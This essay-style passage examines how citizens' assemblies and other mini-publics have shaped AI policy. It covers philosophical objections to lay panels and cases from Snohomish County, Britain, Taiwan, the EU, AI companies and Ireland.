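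Because the rule says "unless", the tests go ahead if the independent body can't agree on an estimate. If the rule instead required tests only when the body found that the chance was above 0.4%, the same deadlock would let the company release the model at once. Experts disagree so widely that deadlock is quite likely, so the panel should vote separately on who has to prove what. Lay people can answer that question because it is about fairness and caution.

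The 0.4% threshold also depends on a value judgment, because it counts every death equally. Members might give more weight to deaths in a catastrophe, which could also destroy governments and leave survivors unable to recover. If they gave each of those deaths five times the weight, the threshold would fall to 0.08%, and the year of testing would be justified even on the lower estimate. Specialists have no special authority to choose that weight, though they can calculate the threshold that follows from it.

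Members who want to reach a decision immediately don't have to know which expert is right, only how sure they are. Someone who gives the second expert a 3% chance of being right, and the first a 97% chance, should put the overall chance of catastrophe at

0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 0.1% ≈ 0.4%.

Even a small doubt about the reassuring expert therefore justifies the tests. This makes the panel's job easier, but it also lets organisers steer the result. If they replaced the second expert with someone who put the chance at 90%, a member would need only 0.3% confidence in that person to reach the same threshold. That is another reason to show a panel the whole spread of expert opinion.

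### Brennan's objection and Landemore's reply

Some critics doubt that lay people should have even this much influence. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to have an incompetent body impose high-stakes decisions on them. He thinks that most citizens know little about politics, that the most politically engaged often reason like sports fans, and that discussion doesn't reliably fix either problem. He is willing to consider giving more political power to people who know more. His argument is more pressing when a decision could affect everyone alive, because competence matters most when mistakes can't be undone.

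A lottery doesn't select for competence, so Brennan's objection applies to mini-publics too. The lack of a mandate from voters is a separate objection, which would apply even to a panel of experts. But competence requires more than technical knowledge. A company's engineers may know far more about a model than any panel member, but also hold several million dollars in shares that depend on its release. A fair comparison is between a briefed panel and the people who would otherwise decide.

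Landemore replies in *Democratic Reason* (2012) that a group's judgment depends on how differently its members think as well as on their individual ability. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point, while someone in a mixed group may see a way forward.

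For numerical estimates, there is an exact formula:

(error of the group's average)² = average of the members' squared errors − average squared distance between the members and the group's average.

Suppose that 40% of people approve an AI agent's requests without reading them. Three engineers guess 50%, 52% and 54%, and three lay people guess 20%, 45% and 64%. For the engineers, the formula gives a squared error of about 147 − 3 = 144, so their average guess is off by 12 points. For the lay people, it gives about 334 − 325 = 9, so their average guess is off by only 3 points, even though their individual guesses were further off on average.

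The formula is always true, but it doesn't guarantee that lay people's mistakes will cancel out. If they had guessed 60%, 70% and 80%, their average would have been wrong by 30 points. The conditions of Hong and Page's theorem are also demanding, since the solvers must already be reasonably good at the problem. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's mathematics doesn't support the broad claim that diversity beats ability.

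Landemore's reply is therefore convincing for some parts of AI policy and weak for others. Members of a mixed panel have seen people of different ages and occupations use software, so they can point out that a warning will confuse an elderly parent or that an exhausted nurse will click through it. They have no comparable experience of losing control of an advanced AI system. Most of what they know about that comes from the same films, headlines and briefing, so they are likely to make similar mistakes.

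Landemore's argument would be better applied to the experts who estimate the chance of catastrophe. People who build AI models could work alongside security specialists, biologists and investigators of industrial accidents, who are less likely to share their blind spots. Their separate estimates, with reasons, would be much more useful to a lay panel than a single agreed number.

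## Have legislators and regulators used the results?

No legislature appears to have passed an AI law that it clearly wouldn't have passed without a mini-public. Taiwan comes closest, having passed a law on fraudulent advertising within four months of an online deliberation. Elsewhere, officials have mostly thanked panels for their work, promised to consider it, or taken steps they had already planned.

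Counting adopted recommendations overstates a panel's influence. If a county adopts 20 of 35 recommendations but would have adopted 15 of them anyway, the panel changed only five policies. Nobody can observe what officials would have done otherwise, so the best evidence is what they wanted before the panel met and whether governments without a panel adopted the same policies.

### Snohomish County

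Two county councilmembers, Nate Nehring and Jared Mead, sponsored a resolution supporting the Snohomish assembly after local reporters revealed that city staff in Washington State were using ChatGPT to write speeches and draft policy. Mead told KNKX that he expected some "crazy and unimplementable" ideas and some awesome ones that the council could not have thought of. But the council did not promise to adopt any recommendations, and Mehr Demokratie notes that the council alone decides what happens to them.

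Members were due to present their report on 8 July 2026. The following week, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported the council's recognition, which doesn't commit the county to any action. Both councilmembers were due to speak at an online event about the assembly on 2 November. New America's announcement of the event, *Assembling in the Age of AI*, describes the 35 recommendations but no resulting policy, and the county doesn't appear to have adopted one by early December. Five months is a short time for a county to draft an ordinance, so it is too early to call this a refusal.

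The council did act on data centres, which some assembly members had wanted to discuss. *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026) reported a pause of at least six months on new data centres. The council approved it on 25 June, about two weeks before the assembly was due to present its report, and there is no evidence that the assembly prompted it. Anyone who later compares the council's decisions with the members' environmental appendix could easily mistake the pause for a result of the assembly.

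If the county starts telling residents when staff use AI, that will also be weak evidence of influence, because the county could have borrowed the rule from Washington State's 2023 guidelines, which advised state employees to label AI-generated content. An oversight board with seats for ordinary residents would be better evidence, because county officials would have been unlikely to think of that themselves.

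### The British guidance on explanations

The two British juries of 2019 had a better chance of influencing policy because the ICO commissioned them before writing its guidance. In May 2020 the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. Under the guidance, organisations should fit the explanation to the context by considering the field in which the system works, its effect on the person, the kind of data, the urgency of the decision and the audience.

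This is close to what most jurors thought. But the people the ICO consulted from industry had also stressed context, so the ICO might well have written something similar without the juries.

The guidance also departs from the jurors' votes for accurate but unexplained systems in health care. It asks organisations to justify using a system that people can't interpret, and to add tools that help explain its results. The ICO had limited freedom to follow the jurors, because data protection law already entitled people to "meaningful information" about the logic of some automated decisions.

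The juries therefore probably gave the ICO more confidence in a flexible approach, and examples to support it, but were not the source of that approach. The guidance also isn't a statutory code, so an organisation that ignores it breaks no rule unless it also breaks the underlying law.

### Taiwan's law on fraudulent advertising

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 of the people who volunteered. They met online for a day on Stanford's platform to discuss how to keep online information trustworthy. One of the main problems was ads that used celebrity deepfakes to sell fake investments. According to Tang, participants overwhelmingly wanted online platforms to verify who paid for ads and to share liability for victims' losses.

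The cabinet approved a bill in May, and legislators passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July. Large platforms must now verify advertisers, disclose who placed an ad and whether it uses a deepfake, and remove fraudulent ads when the authorities notify them. A platform that fails can share liability for the losses. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about US$33,000) under the act for failing to disclose required information about advertisers.

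The law closely matches what the participants wanted, but its main idea was older. In 2023 legislators had already amended the law on investment advice so that platforms could share liability for fraudulent investment advertisements, the kind of fraud that worried people most. Officials therefore favoured the approach before anyone received a text message.

The deliberation may still have helped extend the rule to other advertisements quickly. No party had a majority in the new legislature, and evidence of broad public support would have made it harder for any party to side with the platforms. Comparing the ministry's drafts from before and after the March event would show whether participants also changed the law's content. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to credit them with adding some political support for the law, but not with coming up with it.

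### Advice that came too late

The EU's AI Act mainly requires people to label deepfakes. The Belgian panel on AI wanted the EU to treat them as a higher risk, but it had no realistic chance of changing the act's approach because EU negotiators had agreed on its content in December 2023, about two months before the panel first met.

Two years later, some governments did want to go further. On 26 February 2026, Ireland's minister of state for AI, Niamh Smyth, told members of the Irish parliament that Ireland was pressing for a change to the act that would ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent (Oireachtas, 2026). This is partly what the Belgians had asked for, but Ireland's position much more likely had other causes. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had enabled users to make such images, and Ireland's AI advisory council had recommended a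 ban.

The panel might have had more influence on the EU's AI Act if Belgium had convened it in 2022, when the details were still open. But good timing helps only if someone with power wants the panel's advice. In Colorado, Stanford's poll took place while the state's AI act was still in dispute, but companies and campaigners negotiated the replacement in private.

### What companies changed

The clearest change by an AI company came from a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot through a website. The exercise doesn't quite count as a mini-public, because participants had no briefing or group discussion. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the "constitution" used to train its Claude 3 models. The change is small, but an outsider can trace it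 from the public's answers to a particular product.

The influence of Meta's forums is harder to trace. The company says they inform its work, but it doesn't appear to have published a list matching each result to a product decision. Participants in 2023 favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if people could see and delete them. When Meta added memory to its assistant in early 2025, it let users delete what the assistant had stored. But OpenAI had offered similar controls a year earlier without taking part in that forum, and competition and privacy law would probably have led Meta to the same design without it.

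A better test of influence is whether the company follows the participants when doing so would cost it money. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements and posts to show them. It told users beforehand, but in most countries gave them no way to opt out. This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result, because the question then was about improving the service, not about advertising. But it falls short of the combination of knowledge and control that participants in all four countries came to favour.

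### Ireland's undecided assembly

Ireland has more experience of citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, and members of its governing parties have been asking for one on AI for a year. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee on AI published its first interim report. RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI* lists a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology among the report's 85 recommendations. The committee wanted the assembly to provide "inclusive public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics", according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*.

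Parliament debated the report in February. The committee's chair, Malcolm Byrne, repeated the call, and an opposition member, Darren O'Rourke, said the discussion had to move beyond "the echo chambers of experts". Smyth said a "civic open discussion" was a really good idea but didn't commit the government to an assembly.

The committee repeated its recommendation in a second report on 9 June. That day its vice chair, James Geoghegan, urged the government to set up a citizens' assembly. He argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that previous assemblies had built momentum on difficult questions and that AI would affect every part of society. Geoghegan belongs to Fine Gael, which is in government.

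A week later the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, answered questions on AI policy. He offered other forms of consultation: regular meetings with stakeholders, and a forum where the government, trade unions and employers would examine AI's effects on work (Oireachtas, 2026). He also agreed that the government should consult young people about AI, as it had on child poverty.

The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reports that the Taoiseach announced the workplace forum in October. The day before, he was due to bring his ministers a plan for a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). Geoghegan was still proposing a citizens' assembly on 3 November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*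 (2026). So the government has been friendly to the idea but has not yet agreed to it.

The government's alternatives serve different purposes. A cabinet committee can stop ministers from working against one another. Unions and employers know far more about workplaces than most people, but they represent organised interests, and their forum won't cover how hospitals or schools should treat the people who use them. The government could fairly reply that an assembly would take many months, while some decisions on AI must be made now.

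The committee cannot convene an assembly by itself. In the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025), Martin explained that both houses of parliament set up citizens' assemblies by resolution, and the government normally has the votes to pass or block one. Even a firm government promise may not lead to an assembly. The previous government had committed to four, but the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2024) shows that it had completed three by May 2024, when a member was still asking when it would set up the fourth, on education.

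### How open consultations compare

Most governments that want the public's views on AI still ask anyone interested to write in. A 2025 study of such consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia found that fewer than 1% of people in each country took part. Officials made little effort to reach a wider public and showed few signs of having responded to the comments.

The low turnout matters less than it seems to, because who takes part is more important than how many do. The Belgian panel included only 60 people, far less than 1% of the country's nearly 12 million. A government could improve its consultations considerably by recording who replied and looking for missing groups.

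The lack of a response is a more serious problem, and convening a panel doesn't solve it. Snohomish County consulted its residents far more carefully than most governments do, but they too are still waiting to learn what it will do. When a US agency consults the public on a binding rule, it usually has to answer the significant comments on its draft, and a court can overturn the rule if it doesn't. American governments have no such duty to answer a civic assembly's recommendations. A county could therefore use both methods, by turning an assembly's recommendations into a draft rule and then inviting everyone to comment on it.

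### What happens to recommendations in general

Mini-publics on other subjects have a longer record. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (OECD, 2020) includes data on what authorities did with the recommendations in 55 cases. They carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three quarters of these cases, and none in only six.

Those figures are encouraging but probably too high. The OECD knew the outcome of fewer than one in five of the 289 cases it had collected, and organisers are more likely to publicise a success. If authorities had ignored most of the recommendations in all the remaining cases, the share would fall from three quarters to about 15%. The true share is unknown but must lie between those two figures.

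The figures also don't show how many of these policies the authorities would have adopted anyway. Vincent Jacquet and Ramon van der Does, political scientists who have reviewed research on the consequences of mini-publics, distinguish between whether the final decision matches a panel's advice and whether policymakers really considered that advice. A match is much easier to measure, because a researcher can compare two documents. To find out whether officials considered the advice, a researcher has to interview them or read their drafts.

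*Cherry-Picking Participation* (2018), by Joan Font and colleagues, followed 571 proposals from mini-publics and other participatory processes in Spanish towns. Authorities were more likely to carry out a proposal if it was cheap, didn't challenge existing policy much and had support within the administration.

This may be reasonable, since a town can't afford everything its residents suggest, but it means that the proposals most likely to be adopted are those that least needed a panel's support. If the same pattern holds for AI, notices that tell people they are talking to a chatbot will be adopted more readily than the Swiss levy on job losses or an Irish health regulator with power to impose penalties. The first thing to check when measuring a panel's influence is therefore what happened to its expensive or unwelcome recommendations.

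### Does following the advice make a decision more legitimate?

Officials might use a mini-public to make people more willing to accept a decision. Germann and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment in Ireland, in which people judged political decisions made with or without a mini-public. Respondents saw decisions that involved one as more legitimate mainly when politicians followed its advice.

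Ignoring the advice can even leave a government with less political support than if it had never asked. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere ran a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with a decision by elected politicians alone, a mini-public raised political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and lowered support when the government adopted none. Most governments adopt some recommendations and reject others, and people who read a short description in a survey may react differently from voters who have heard months of argument. Even so, a council unwilling to change its AI policy would probably do better not to convene an assembly about it.

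These results also create a bad incentive, because a government that gains support only by agreeing with its panel has a reason to ask questions that it expects to get convenient answers. Petit and Oleart call this citizenwashing. Public approval of the process is therefore weak evidence that the panel had any influence.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks the public should not have to follow a mini-public's conclusions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that democratic citizens must be able to see the laws they live under as ones they could accept for their own reasons. If a mini-public decides for them, they have to defer blindly to a few people they didn't choose and can't remove.

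Supporters usually reply that the panel resembles the public, so its conclusion is what the public would think after studying the question. Lafont answers that the panel resembles the public less as its members learn. Suppose that 40% of the public wants companies to obtain a licence before releasing powerful AI models, and that support on a perfectly representative panel rises from 40% to 70%. If no supporters changed their minds, half of the original opponents did. The 70% figure may be an excellent estimate of support if the whole public studied the question, but it gives an opponent who wasn't on the panel little reason to think that she would have changed her mind.

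Another reply is that everyone already defers to people they know little about, including the regulators who approve medicines. No society could manage without such deference, but the reply works only if some accountable body makes the final decision. Regulators have to apply rules that elected legislators wrote, voters can remove those legislators, and people can often challenge the regulators' decisions in court. A panel that disbands after three weekends faces no such checks.

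A more convincing reply is that deference needn't be blind. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that citizens can use a mini-public as a trusted source of information, as they might a friend who has studied the subject and has nothing to gain. Oregon puts this into practice with small panels of voters who study a ballot measure and write a page of findings and arguments, which the state includes in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. Readers can follow the panel, disagree with it or ignore it. Ireland's referendum on abortion similarly left the final decision to the whole electorate.

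Few countries would hold a referendum on the error rate of a welfare system, so legislatures have to provide the accountability for most AI rules. Lafont does not object to panels that inform this kind of debate, and would like them to challenge majority opinion or draw attention to questions that politicians neglect.

A legislator can answer much of her objection by explaining the panel's reasons instead of relying on its authority. For example, a legislator arguing for human checks could explain that about five in six of the people flagged by a "95% accurate" fraud detector could be innocent. Anyone can examine that argument, whereas a legislator who says only that the panel voted for human checks is asking the public to defer to it.

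### Duties to answer

A duty to respond leaves the final decision with elected politicians but makes it harder for them to ignore a report. Some arrangements require much more of politicians than others.

| Arrangement | What officials have to do | What it asks of a legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County's assembly | Receive the report and decide what to do with it | Very little, because silence is allowed |
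| Ireland's citizens' assemblies | Refer the report to a parliamentary committee, and give a government response to the recommendations | Committee time and a public position, but no duty to agree |
| The permanent system in German-speaking Belgium | Discuss the recommendations with the citizens, give reasons for rejecting any, and report on progress later | Defending a refusal to the people who made the proposal |
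| Mixed committees of the Brussels regional parliament | Deliberate with the citizens, usually 15 legislators and 45 residents, and report within six months on what followed | Several days of work and some responsibility for the result |

The Irish model is probably the easiest to copy. Ó Cathasaigh's *Citizens’ Assembly on Education* records an exchange in which he asked, as a member of parliament, how to keep assembly reports from being "idly left on a shelf". The Taoiseach replied that the government had to consider the recommendations but didn't have to accept every one, and that they would go to a committee.

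That model can be slow. Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss published its report in April 2023, and government departments were still drafting their detailed response in May 2024. Thirteen months is a long time for advice about AI, so a duty to answer also needs a deadline. Three months might be enough for a county to respond to 35 recommendations, as long as it could answer some of them by explaining why it needs more time.

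A more ambitious promise to act on an assembly's proposals is not necessarily a stronger commitment. President Emmanuel Macron promised the members of the French climate convention that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He later rejected some of them, and his government weakened others. In 2021, the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. A promise to explain each rejection would have been easier to keep.

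In the mixed Brussels committees, legislators hear the evidence themselves, so they are less likely to dismiss a recommendation because they don't understand how the citizens reached it. But experienced politicians may dominate the discussion. This could be a particular risk with AI if a party has already taken a position on a bill and its members come to defend it.

A duty to answer would also make a panel's influence much easier to measure. Before the first weekend, the county could publish its draft AI policy and a list of the changes it already planned. After the vote, it would mark each recommendation as already planned, adopted because of the assembly, adopted in a changed form, or rejected, and give its reasons. Officials might still exaggerate how much they had listened, but residents could check the answers against the earlier draft.
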